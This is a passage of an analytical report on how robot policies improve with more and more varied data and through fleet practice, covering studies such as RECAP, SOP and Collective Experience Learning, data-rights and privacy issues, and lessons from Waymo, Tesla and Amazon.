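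Generalist, Zheng and colleagues, Xiaomi and *UniWAM* (2026) all report prediction error and real-robot success for models trained on growing datasets, and both improved together. This is the best evidence that prediction error is a useful guide to robot performance. But with only four or five dataset sizes, any two measures that improve steadily will correlate strongly. To show that prediction error adds information about success, researchers would have to run Cowling's check, which tests whether it predicts success better than the number of hours of data does.

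### Variety and volume

A robot model usually learns more from an hour of data in a new kitchen than from another hour in the same one. *Physical AI* calls this the most consistent finding on data scaling in robotics. In the largest early test, which *HubEgo-100K* (2026) reviews, Lin and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials. Performance in new settings roughly followed a power law in the number of environments and objects, which mattered far more than the number of demonstrations. Physical Intelligence then varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while holding the number of unique samples constant. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally improved with more locations, and the 104-location model came close to one trained in the test homes.

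Choosing pretraining data that looks relevant can give worse results than sampling at random. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built three pretraining sets of equal size from the AgiBot World collection and tested the resulting models on four tasks, such as pouring water and making a sandwich. A random tenth of the recordings from every task gave an average score of 0.46. The tenth of tasks most relevant to the test gave 0.36, although more of the recordings in that set showed the skills needed. All the recordings from a random tenth of the scenarios gave 0.33.

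*Mind to Hand* offers a formula for why repetition loses value. It counts the effective amount of data as

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the amount of unique data, R is the number of times training repeats it, and R* is a fitted constant. Even with endless repeats, D′ never exceeds U(1 + R*). A robot doing one job makes new recordings instead of replaying old ones, so the formula applies only loosely to a working fleet. *RynnValue* (2026) comes closer to that case. In models that judge how far a robot has got with a task, more recordings of the same tasks stopped helping almost immediately, while recordings of new tasks kept reducing the error.

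But the amount of data still matters within each skill. In *GE-Act 2.0*, wiping had 824 hours of training data and a success rate of 76.7%, while sweeping, a similar movement, had 65 hours and 3.3%. Zips had 16 hours, and the robots failed all 240 attempts. Across 19 groups of skills, ten times as many hours were associated with roughly seven times the odds of success, equivalent to the difference between a 10% success rate and one of about 44%. Some of this correlation may arise because people record more data for tasks that are easy for robots.

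Some kinds of variety do little good. Shi and colleagues found that a model pretrained on a single robot could adapt to other robots as well as one pretrained on many, given enough fine-tuning data. Variety among the people giving demonstrations hurt performance. When two people make the same movement at different speeds, the model gets conflicting examples of what to do in the same situation. Correcting for speed raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain as using 2.5 times as much pretraining data.

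The variety in the training data also has to match the variety the robot will face. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), practising with one object in more scenes raised success in unfamiliar scenes by over 30 percentage points, but the gain did not carry over to unfamiliar objects.

Generalist says its experiments show that data quality and diversity matter more than volume. Its published table is weak evidence for this. The table compares eight datasets from outside data-collection partners, some covering specific tasks and others letting people do anything. The best and worst differ by less than 5% in prediction error, and Generalist doesn't give their sizes. If α were 0.1, a dataset 1.6 times as large would produce the same difference. The ranking also depends on the measure. One dataset had nearly the worst prediction error but came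 first or second on a test of whether the model's proposed movements resemble those people make, which Generalist thinks may help with later reinforcement learning.

The dispute is partly artificial, because collecting data in more places normally produces more hours too. Ma and colleagues separated the two effects in simulation and found that success rose faster when tasks and scenes grew along with the hours than when only the hours grew.

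### Is data still the limit?

Generalist put the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data" in its GEN-0 announcement. Eight months later, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* suggested that data volume was "the primary bottleneck for further generalization".

Generalist supports its heading with the size and growth rate of its data collection, which measure supply. The company's own curves show that performance still improves with more data, so data still limits performance in the ordinary sense. The claim is more reasonable if it means that a well-funded company can now get the data it needs.

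Xiaomi found that changing the amount of data affected prediction error more than changing the model's size, and so called data the bottleneck. Its robot trials support this less clearly, because model size mattered at least as much there. Going from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters raised success from 61% to 79%, or about 9 percentage points per doubling. Going from 2,500 to 20,000 hours of data raised it from 53% to 75%, or about 7 points per doubling.

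The two findings are compatible, because a model can have too little data at 20,000 hours and too few parameters at 270,000. But Generalist benefits if customers and investors believe that it has solved the data shortage, while Xiaomi has paid for 100,000 hours of recordings and benefits if people believe that such data is what robot developers lack. NVIDIA, whose researchers led the EgoScale study, sells the chips used for training, so it benefits from demand for larger models and more data. These interests don't make the measurements wrong, but the developers ran most of these tests on their own models, so independent replication would help.

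### What the curves can say about 2030

The curves do support the forecast that robots should become competent at a wider range of tasks if data collections keep growing. Going from 20,000 hours to the 10 million that JD.com plans to collect, a 500-fold increase, would cut prediction error by 46% at α = 0.1.

How reliable those robots would be is much less certain, because the forecast depends heavily on which study it is based on. In Xiaomi's trials, eight times as much data cut the failure rate from 47% to 25%. If that trend continued, the rate would drop to about 4% at 10 million hours, which would make a robot nearly useful. Reaching 1% would take around 800 million hours, close to Goldberg's 100,000 years. The same calculation with the first and last results of *GE-Act 2.0* gives a failure rate of about 34% at 10 million hours. The two studies used different tasks and kinds of data,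 and neither was designed for such a long extrapolation.

Small numbers of trials add to the uncertainty. If a robot succeeds in 30 of 40 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. *Physical AI* warns that such results only loosely constrain the exponents fitted to them.

Developers can also make robots reliable in ways other than broad pretraining. GEN-0's 99% came from adding data for particular tasks, and a developer can choose jobs where this is affordable. Better methods also help, as the speed correction showed. General data may not solve some other problems at all. For example, *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found that the amount of data needed for a task rises steeply as the task requires finer precision.

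The curves also leave out the flywheel, because they describe models trained on data that people gathered beforehand. *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) proposes a scaling law for robots that keep learning at work, in which errors on future tasks fall as a robot accumulates experience that it has checked and can reuse. The paper presents the law as a hypothesis and proposes testing it by holding the underlying models fixed and measuring errors and the need for teaching as the experience grows.

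## How a working fleet improves its own software

Robots can already use their own attempts to improve the policy they run, at least on a fixed set of tasks. Of the four studies that describe how, one comes from Physical Intelligence, and AgiBot's researchers wrote or co-wrote the other three. The largest of those three had 96 robots practising the same job at once. All four studies still needed people to supervise the attempts and put the objects back.

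### One turn of the loop

In the largest study, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, had the 96 robots practise packing phones. Each robot puts a manual, a cable, a charger, a phone case and a phone into a box and closes the lid, which takes two to three minutes. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. Attempt. A person lays out the parts. The robot sends three camera images and its joint positions to a server, which runs the policy and returns the next 30 movements, about one second's worth. Operators watch for danger throughout.
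2. Record and judge. The robot's computer stores the whole attempt, about 3,500 moments and 1.58 gigabytes of data. An operator marks it as a success or a failure, and only then does it go to the training servers.
3. Train. The servers keep adjusting one shared policy, using recordings from the whole fleet. This step needs no routine human work.
4. Send back. The servers that steer the robots switch to the new version. Meanwhile, a person unpacks the box and puts everything back for the next attempt.

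One turn of the data flywheel can be quick. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a fleet of 16 AgiBot robots, it took a median of 41 seconds for a finished attempt to reach the learner and 38 seconds for a new policy to reach a robot.

AgiBot's systems gain some of this speed by sending each new policy straight to the robots, without separate trials to show that it beats the old one. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but a factory owner may not want software that changes mid-shift. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety.

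### Learning from failed attempts

The most direct way to learn from a robot's failures is to have a person step in just before they happen, as in human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger). An operator watches the robot and takes control to steer it back to safety. The policy then trains on the operator's corrections, so it learns to recover from its own mistakes.

Such corrections can improve a policy far more than extra demonstrations. *SOP* (2026), an AgiBot paper, compares the two on restocking shop shelves. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised a policy's success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The practice used a small fleet, so the total may have been closer to 12 robot-hours.

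However, every robot needs a skilled person's attention. In the recordings Yu and colleagues kept from this kind of training, people were steering 40 to 75% of the time, depending on the task. Adding robots didn't always help. On a stool-assembly task, policies trained with four or eight robots succeeded 80% of the time, but one trained with 16 succeeded only 63% of the time. Yu and colleagues suggest that operators may not have been able to keep up, though the data also changed in other ways.

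Physical Intelligence's method, RECAP, also learns from attempts that nobody corrected. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same name trained with it. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second neural network, the value function, then learns to predict from any moment in a recording how many steps remain until the task is done. A failed attempt counts as having a very large number of steps left.

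The value function makes it possible to grade individual movements, even though people only graded the whole attempt. Before the end of an attempt, the grade, or advantage, is

A = V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t) − N

where V(o) is minus the number of steps that the value function expects to remain in situation o, o_t is the situation now, and o_{t+N} is the situation N steps later. Suppose a robot folding a shirt has 300 steps to go. Fifty steps later, the value function expects 230 more. The advantage is −230 + 300 − 50 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of schedule. If it drops the shirt instead and now has 400 steps to go, the advantage is −150. (The real system rescales these numbers, but the logic is the same.)

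RECAP labels each movement "positive" or "negative" depending on whether its grade passes a threshold for that task. The policy trains on both kinds, with the label as part of its input, so it learns what each looks like. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the "positive" label. RECAP automatically labels human corrections "positive", which assumes that the operator knew what to do.

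Amin and colleagues report that RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on their hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Corrections alone would probably not have achieved this. Amin and colleagues note that human takeovers disrupt the robot's work, operators vary in quality, and rescuing a robot does little to make it faster.

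RECAP works in rounds. The robots collect attempts, the developers train a new policy, and the robots try again. In each round, the developers retrain the original pretrained model on all the data collected so far, because continuing from the previous round's policy risked gradual drift. One round often produced a large gain.

### Streaming experience from many robots

SOP removes the wait between rounds. Robots upload each attempt as they finish it, a central learner trains continuously, and new versions go back to the fleet. SOP can be used with different learning methods, including HG-DAgger and RECAP. With HG-DAgger, ten robots sharing a single policy practised restocking shelves, folding laundry and assembling boxes for three hours. The policy reached success rates of 94%, 96% and 98% respectively. About 70% of the shop items in the restocking test had probably turned up during practice,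 so the 94% mostly reflects performance on familiar goods.

More robots made learning faster but less efficient. One robot took 174 minutes to reach an 80% success rate at restocking, while four took 72. That is a 2.4-fold speed-up from four times the robots, although the paper calls it approximately linear. The four robots used 4.8 robot-hours to reach 80%, compared with 2.9 for the single robot. A company that prioritizes speed would still prefer the larger fleet, which also reached a higher success rate after three hours, 92.5% compared with 80.5%.

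In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang and colleagues combined this kind of streaming with a more ambitious form of reinforcement learning. They used 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks. Four involved restocking shelves. The other four, which took three to five minutes each, were making tea, making fruit juice, making cocktails and packing shoes. The robots practised for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours in total, but they had already been trained on 652.5 hours of recordings, including 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways to fail.

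The robot earns a reward only if it finishes the task, and a network called a critic estimates how likely each possible movement is to lead to that reward. Earlier steps that usually lead to success therefore get high ratings, even though they earn no reward themselves. Training then shifts the policy towards movements that the critic rates highly, while keeping it fairly close to what it learned from demonstrations. Failed attempts help because the critic learns from them which situations tend to end in failure.

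| Training method | Restocking tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Human takeovers (HG-DAgger) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Wang and colleagues, before fleet practice | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Wang and colleagues, after fleet practice | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The paper describes 0.95 as an average success rate, but the scores on long tasks include partial credit. Trained evaluators scored each step of making tea, for example, and gave half a point if the robot needed a second try. If a task had seven independent steps and the robot completed each 91% of the time, it would complete all seven only about half the time. Failures may cluster in the same attempts, which would make the rate of full completion higher.

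The table's comparison with other methods is also uneven. HG-DAgger had about the same 60 robot-hours of practice, and RECAP had about 120 in two rounds, but neither used the recordings of deliberate failures. The fairest measure of the fleet's contribution is therefore the difference between the last two rows, which is 7 points overall and 12 on the long tasks.

How much a fleet learns from its experience also depends heavily on the learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues' method predicts a range of possible outcomes for each situation, so that rare successes aren't lost in an average. When they replaced it with an older method that predicts a single number, fleet practice raised the long-task score by only 6 points, from 0.72 to 0.78. Their own method doubled that gain with no extra robots. Competitors with smaller fleets could therefore catch up by finding better algorithms.

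No method is best at every task. Within SOP, human takeovers gave the best results, particularly for restocking. In Wang and colleagues' tests, RECAP was much better than takeovers at making tea (0.84 against 0.60) but worse at packing shoes (0.70 against 0.90). AgiBot's researchers built their own versions of RECAP for these tests, and Physical Intelligence might have got better results with it.

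### What 96 robots learned

Human takeovers require more operators as the fleet grows. Yu and colleagues designed Collective Experience Learning to avoid this. People teach the policy at the start, and then the robots learn from one another. The robots copy only actions from successful attempts, and failures determine which of those actions they practise most.

When an attempt fails, software takes about three seconds of the recording from just before the end. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for the ten most similar stretches, comparing camera images and joint positions. The fleet's shared policy then trains more often on what the successful robots did in and around those stretches. For example, if one robot can't get a plug into a socket, the policy trains more on successful insertions, including those by other robots.

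The paper also gives a simplified mathematical argument for concentrating on weak points. If a job consists of independent stages, the benefit of one training example from a stage rises with the square of that stage's failure rate. An example from a stage that fails 20% of the time helps 16 times as much as one from a stage that fails 5% of the time. In a real policy the stages share one network, so training on one can affect the others, but the argument shows why a random sample of successes is a poor training set.

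Yu and colleagues tested the policies on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 120 trials per task. For comparison, six people steered the robots through the same tasks by remote control.

| Task | Demonstrations only | After human takeovers | After fleet practice | Robots practising | People steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 16 | 90.8% |
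| Folding T-shirts | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 16 | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 16 | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 32 | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 96 | 75.0% |

Most of the improvement came from human corrections, which raised the average success rate from 36% to 81%. The fleet's own practice then raised it to 97%. That second gain matters more commercially because it cut the failure rate from 19% to under 3%. The policies also did better than the average person steering the robots, though that is an easier standard than people using their own hands. The operators' skill varied widely, with one packing 5 of 20 phones and two others packing 19.

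On phone packing, final success rose with fleet size. The policy started at 79.2%, and practice lowered it to 50.8% with four robots and 70.8% with eight, but raised it to 86.7% with 16, 92.5% with 32, 95.0% with 64 and 98.3% with 96. Practice with eight robots also lowered success on stool assembly, from 81.7% to 75.0%. On all five tasks, the policy finished below its starting success rate with the smallest fleet tested, though for flowers and T-shirts the drop was only two or three trials out of 120. Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets may not collect enough varied successes to match the failures they run into.

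Each robot practised for the same length of time, so a larger fleet also had more data. The results therefore don't show whether 96 robots practising for a day learn more than 16 robots practising for six days. Going from 16 to 96 robots gave the policy about six times as much data and cut failures from 13.3% to 1.7%. In Xiaomi's pretraining trials, eight times as much data only roughly halved the failure rate. For reliability at a specific job, practice on that job is much more efficient than general data.

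The 96-robot policy failed twice in 120 trials and the 64-robot policy six times, which is too small a difference to show that the extra 32 robots helped. The 96-robot policy's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 94% to 99.5%. At the measured 98.3%, a robot packing one phone every three minutes would fail two or three times in an eight-hour shift, so someone would still need to be nearby.

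Experience alone was not enough to produce these gains, and a company that simply retrained its robots on their saved successes could make them worse. Yu and colleagues repeated the 16-robot training on phone packing but picked successful recordings at random instead of using failures to choose them. The resulting policy succeeded 64.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% in the original run and 79.2% before either run. Other changes also hurt performance. Updating the robots' policy five times as often, for example, lowered success to 75.0%.

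This sensitivity is also a reason to be somewhat cautious about the best results. The standard settings beat every alternative in these tests, which used the same two robots as the main evaluation. If the researchers picked the settings because they worked well on those robots, the headline figures are probably slightly too high.

The same study also shows how much skilled human help is worth. The researchers trained one robot with RLT, which adds a small correcting network on top of the existing policy. The robot made only about 40 complete attempts at packing a phone, with people in control about 40% of the time. It reached 85.0%, nearly as good as the 16-robot fleet, which would have made some 1,600 attempts if it worked at the pace of the 96. Fleet practice replaces scarce expert attention with robot time, which makes sense only if robot time is cheap. But RLT did not improve stool assembly.

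### A day's practice and the people it took

The 96-robot phone-packing run started at 10:37 and ended at 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch. The fleet completed 9,834 episodes, or individual attempts. There were 30 faults on 22 robots, from lost network connections to joint and battery problems. Some faults affected several robots at once. If each of those counts as one event, the fleet had a fault about every 22 minutes.

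The fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time to these faults, because the software restarted each affected robot separately while the rest kept working. The researchers estimate that the fleet would have completed about 14% fewer attempts if all the robots had stopped for five minutes after every fault. The difference grows with fleet size. At the same fault rate, a fleet of 1,024 robots that restarted together would spend about 71% of its time waiting. Robots also need to work at their own pace, because the fleet would have collected only a third as much experience if each policy update had waited for every robot to finish an attempt.

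Resets and other pauses took far more time than faults. On average, 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any moment outside the lunch break. Faults accounted for just over one of the 31 that were not moving.

People had to label and reset about 24 attempts a minute. An attempt typically lasted 3.2 minutes and a full cycle 4.1, leaving almost a minute between attempts. If one person was busy for that whole gap each time, the fleet needed about 22 people, or one for every four or five robots. This rough estimate leaves out anyone watching for danger or repairing machines, but it shows that a fleet can still need human labour without expert operators.

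Some of these jobs would disappear when robots do real work. Nobody in a phone factory needs to unpack a finished box, because the conveyor brings new parts. Labelling could also become automatic where a scale, a scanner or the next machine in the line detects bad boxes. *SOP* lists automatic success detection as future work that would reduce the burden on people.

On these figures, the run took about 660 robot-hours and perhaps 150 hours of human work. For a manufacturer that packs phones all year, cutting failures from one in five to one in sixty would easily justify that effort. A household robot has hundreds of chores, and its developer could not practically run a similar 96-robot campaign for each chore in each home. Household robots therefore depend much more on whether practice at one task improves others.

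### Does practice on one job help with another?

None of the four studies demonstrates this. Yu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task. Their tests on unseen robots do show that skill can transfer between robots of the same design doing the same jobs. This is useful because individual robots differ. During the phone-packing run, some robots succeeded in most of their attempts while others failed in most of theirs.

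SOP and Wang and colleagues' system each used one policy for several tasks, so experience from one task could in principle have helped with another. *SOP* comes closest to testing this by comparing RECAP policies trained on a single restocking task with one trained on several. On open coolers, the single-task policy succeeded 86% of the time and the shared one 80%. On freezers, both reached 75%. With 50 trials each, the difference on coolers could easily be chance, so the comparison shows no clear harm from sharing a policy and no visible benefit.

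Other work has found mixed results on how far practice carries over. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, practising with one object in more scenes helped in new scenes but not with new objects. Amin and colleagues' folding robot handled unfamiliar clothes in a new home, but it had already practised folding. Practice could therefore plausibly improve performance at the same job in a new place, but improvement at a different job is still mostly unproven.

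There is even less evidence from paid work. Physical Intelligence's robots assembled boxes that a factory used for real packaging, so useful work and training have at least overlapped. The paper reports that the box-assembly policy improved, but not that the general model became better at anything else as a result. In the stronger version of the flywheel, work for one customer makes the robot better for the next. The later cases of customers adapting the company's models don't show that either.

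A developer could test whether one customer's recordings improve its robots' work for other customers. It would train two copies of its general model, one with that customer's recordings and one without, but otherwise the same way. It would then try both at another customer's site, on a job neither copy had practised. If the copy trained with the recordings needed fewer corrections, the data flywheel would be working across customers.

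### Who can use the recordings

Pooling experience also requires permission. In Yu and colleagues' system, a failure on one robot triggers a search through successful recordings from the whole fleet. If two rival manufacturers owned the robots, a failure at one would trigger a search through video of the other's production line. Both would receive a policy trained on that video, even if neither company saw the other's recordings. A manufacturer might reasonably object to helping a competitor this way, especially if the task succeeded because of its own process.

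A customer can refuse to share its data, but the fleet-size results suggest that its own robots might perform worse as a result. A factory with eight robots that kept its recordings to itself would have made its phone-packing policy worse, while sharing with 88 others would have brought it to 98.3%. Data rights therefore affect the number of robots a company can learn from as much as sales do. A company with 10,000 robots spread over 500 customers can learn from them as one fleet only if the customers agree, and otherwise it may have 500 separate fleets of 20.

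In Europe, whether a robot maker can use data from its customers' robots depends largely on the contract. Under the EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, the maker of a connected product needs a contract with the user before it can use the non-personal data that the product generates. Large customers can negotiate, and those with valuable processes may insist on a private copy of the control policy, trained only on their own data. The maker could offer other customers a discount to persuade them to share their data.

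Withdrawing data later is harder than refusing to provide it, because deleting a recording doesn't remove what the policy learned from it. RECAP restarts each round from the pretrained model, so the developer can leave a former customer's recordings out of the next round. To remove their influence from a policy that has trained continuously for months, the developer needs a saved version from before the customer joined.

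Homes raise a privacy problem because the robot's cameras will record family members, visitors, medicines and documents. European data protection law treats footage of identifiable people as personal data, so the owner's signature on a contract isn't enough to cover a visiting friend or a child. The methods that work best today also need people to judge the results, such as whether a shirt was folded properly, and in a home that could mean a stranger watching a recording of the bedroom.

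Processing more of the data inside the robot would reduce the exposure. It may be necessary anyway, because a robot recording at the phone packers' rate would produce about 24 gigabytes an hour, more than many home connections could upload. The robot could judge its own success, blur faces and send only short clips of failures. But Yu and colleagues' method also needs recordings of successful attempts, which a developer would have to get from consenting homes or its own test sites. Remote takeover is harder to make private because the operator has to see the room while the robot is working.

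## What self-driving cars and warehouse robots show about learning from deployment

Driverless taxis and parcel-sorting arms have collected data from paid work for years, on a far larger scale than any household robot, so they provide the best evidence of how quickly deployment improves a machine. The data helped in both fields, but most of it came only after the machines were good enough to sell, and it was useful mainly for the job that produced it.

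### From Google's first car to 14 cities

Google started its self-driving project in 2009. In 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be using the cars within five years. The project, renamed Waymo in 2016, sent cars onto public roads in the Phoenix area with nobody at the wheel in 2017. It began charging passengers in 2018, usually with an employee still in the driver's seat. It opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, eight years after Brin's prediction.

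Other companies did worse. Elon Musk predicted in April 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's first paid robotaxi rides started in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023, when one dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another car. California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM stopped funding the service in December 2024.

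Waymo's service reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The company doesn't publish its fleet size by city, but Bloomberg estimates reported in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) add up to at least 3,600 cars, more than half of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles. The fleet drives about 50 million autonomous miles a quarter, according to *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026), which works out to roughly 150 miles per car per day.

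Waymo's cars gave a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in September in California alone. But nearly half the miles they now drive carry no passenger, according to state regulator data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. An empty mile can be as useful for training as one with a passenger, but it earns nothing, so passenger fares have to cover its cost.

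At this rate Waymo covers 200 million miles a year, about 0.006% of the 3.3 trillion that Americans drive. Its published totals imply about 31 million miles in the third quarter of 2025, so its quarterly mileage has grown by roughly 60% in a year. If that growth rate continued, Waymo would need another 11 years to reach 1% of American driving. Driverless cars were doing useful paid work by 2020 but still do only a small share of all driving.

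### Does one city's data help in the next?

Waymo now launches in new cities much faster than it used to. The table shows how long it took to go from the first rides for selected members of the public to a service open to anyone.

| City | First public riders | Open to anyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | April 2017 | October 2020 | 3½ years |
| San Francisco | August 2021 | June 2024 | Nearly 3 years |
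| Los Angeles | March 2024 | November 2024 | 8 months |
| San Diego and Tampa | September 2026 | October 2026 | 6 weeks |

The last row combines Compton's report with Waymo's own announcement, *From the road* (2026). Waymo's coverage is also growing quickly in cities it already serves. In October, it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

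A working data flywheel should produce this pattern, but data is only one possible cause. The first riders in Phoenix and San Francisco had an employee at the wheel because the company was still inventing the product. California regulators took time, and the sensors and software design improved between launches. The six weeks also exclude preparation. Waymo announced in November 2025 that it would start driving in Tampa with people at the wheel, ten months before the first public riders.

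Denver may show a limit to how much driving in one city helps in another. Waymo took its first riders there at the same time as in San Diego and Tampa, but Denver was not among the cities it opened to everyone in October. Snow is a plausible reason, since driving in a city like Phoenix provides little data on icy roads.

### How many miles it takes to prove safety

In a peer-reviewed 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's safety researchers found that over 56.7 million driverless miles, the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The margin of error was wide because such crashes are rare, and the researchers were assessing their own employer's product. El Español interprets newer company figures as showing that Waymo's advantage has held up as the company has grown.

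Deaths are harder to assess. About 1.2 people die on US roads per 100 million miles driven. As a rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in *n* trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). A fleet would therefore need to drive 250 million miles without any deaths to show a death rate below the human average. That would take Waymo 15 months at its current pace. One death would raise the requirement to about 400 million miles.

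The developer keeps changing the software during those months, so strictly speaking, the miles driven are evidence for the safety of a mix of older versions rather than the current one. A developer can therefore use fleet data to improve the software faster than it can prove the changes are safe, and waiting for that proof slows the data flywheel.

### Waymo's small fleet and Tesla's large one

Tesla has far more driving data than Waymo. Tesla's customers had driven roughly 7 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software by the end of 2025. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver by the end of September 2025, less than a fiftieth as much. Yet Waymo opened its driverless service more than five years before Tesla gave its first rides without an employee in the car, in January 2026. Waymo had driven only about 20 million miles on public roads by the start of 2020.

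Waymo and Tesla differ in their sensors and goals as well as in how much data they have. Waymo's newest system uses 13 cameras, 6 radars and 4 lidars, which measure distance with laser light. It works only in areas the company has mapped in detail. Tesla relies mainly on about eight cameras and wants its software to work almost anywhere, which is a harder goal but would make each car much cheaper to deploy. The comparison still shows that a huge lead in miles doesn't guarantee an early product.

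Musk has also raised his estimate of how much data is enough. In 2016 he guessed that regulators worldwide would want about 6 billion miles. Tesla's customers passed that figure in late 2025, and in January 2026 he said safe unsupervised driving would require roughly 10 billion.

A large fleet is most useful for learning about rare events. An event that happens once every 10 million miles would have happened about 700 times in Tesla's 7 billion miles and about 13 times in Waymo's 127 million. When a driver takes over, that also marks a moment worth examining, at no cost to Tesla. But drivers take over for many reasons, including impatience, and a recording helps only if the car saves it and the cameras captured what mattered.

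Supervised miles are much weaker evidence of safety than driverless miles. The person at the wheel prevents some of the crashes the software would have had, so engineers have to estimate what would otherwise have happened. On driverless miles, they can count the software's crashes directly. Likewise, a thousand hours of robots working without human help would be better evidence for a robot company than a much larger total with an operator standing by.

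### What more driving data buys

The most detailed published scaling study for driving comes from Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving, or 5.6 million miles. Their models receive five seconds of traffic history and predict how up to eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. The researchers trained 84 models, the largest with 118 million parameters, and fitted this curve to the best results at each level of computing power:

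L(C) = aC^b + L∞

L is the prediction error, C is the computing power used in training, and a and b are fitted constants, with b negative. L∞ is the error that would remain however much computing power the developer used. The curve fitted much better with L∞ than without it, so the gains were already flattening. Baniodeh and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because of the unpredictability of traffic, the limited dataset, repeated training on the same examples or the simplified picture of the scene that the models received.

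The models then drove in simulated 30-second scenarios. A model failed if it caused a collision or if its progress along the route differed greatly from the human driver's. Failures fell as computing power increased, following a similar curve. This agrees with part of Cowling's result for robot arms, that among models of one kind, those with lower prediction error tend to perform better.

The same study implies that training on a much larger fleet's data would take far more computing power. For the best result from a fixed amount of computing power, C, the number of training examples should grow as C^0.44. Making the best use of ten times as much data would therefore take about 190 times as much computing power (10^(1/0.44)), or between 100 and 430 times given the uncertainty in the exponent. This may be feasible because driving models are small. But a company with 50 times as many miles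 as its rival can't expect to get the benefit without also using much more computing power.

Baniodeh and colleagues used only miles that Waymo's safety drivers had driven by hand, and treated manual driving as a mark of quality. Waymo's driverless fleet now covers 5.6 million miles in about ten days. The study is good evidence that more human demonstrations produce better driving, but it doesn't test the data flywheel, because none of its recordings came from a car driving itself.

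Small research models level off much sooner. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares driving models in a simulator and finds that those trained to imitate recordings improved little beyond about 20,000 scenes. Models trained by reinforcement learning had nearly converged by 10,000. A simulator lets a model attempt the same scene many times, so practice can replace some of the recordings. Driving suits this approach because the aim is to avoid contact, so the physics of contact, which simulators handle badly, seldom comes up.

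### A million warehouse robots and 80 sorting machines

Amazon has reported the largest fleet of working robots of any company. *Amazon marks deployment of 1 millionth robot* (Francis, 2025) reports that the fleet reached one million in mid-2025, spread across more than 300 sites. Amazon now wants to use these robots' experience to train other robots, according to *Amazon ma już milion robotów* (Łysoń, 2026). But most of them move goods around a building, and so far their data has been most useful for that task. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* describes DeepFleet, a set of models trained on millions of hours of warehouse data to predict robot traffic. Amazon expected the models to make the robots' travel 10% more efficient.

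Amazon turned to a start-up, Covariant, for help with picking up objects. In 2024 it hired Covariant's founders and took a non-exclusive licence to the company's robot models. *Amazon Boosted by Covariant* describes one of them, RFM-1, which let robots follow commands given as text or images. Amazon hoped the licensed models would help its robots learn more generally. Covariant's fleet was far smaller than Amazon's, but it had spent years picking up goods for paying customers. Amazon still had to buy in this skill despite having hundreds of thousands of robots, which suggests that the number of robots is not what counts.

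Amazon's experience also shows that a robot can easily fail to become a product. In October 2025 it presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several arms to handle packages. By 25 February 2026 Amazon no longer used Blue Jay in its operations, though it planned to keep using the underlying technology, according to an update to the announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). Blue Jay therefore had little time to improve from its own data.

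Amazon's newest model concentrates on perception. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) describes a network with 62 billion parameters that can identify objects, estimate distances and predict what a scene will look like next. It can produce a short output within 200 milliseconds of a new camera image. It scored 58.1 on a test of outlining objects named in words, compared with 54.1 for Meta's specialised SAM 3. Amazon intends it as a base for robots that move around and handle things. These results show that the model is good at perception, but not that robots using it drop fewer items.

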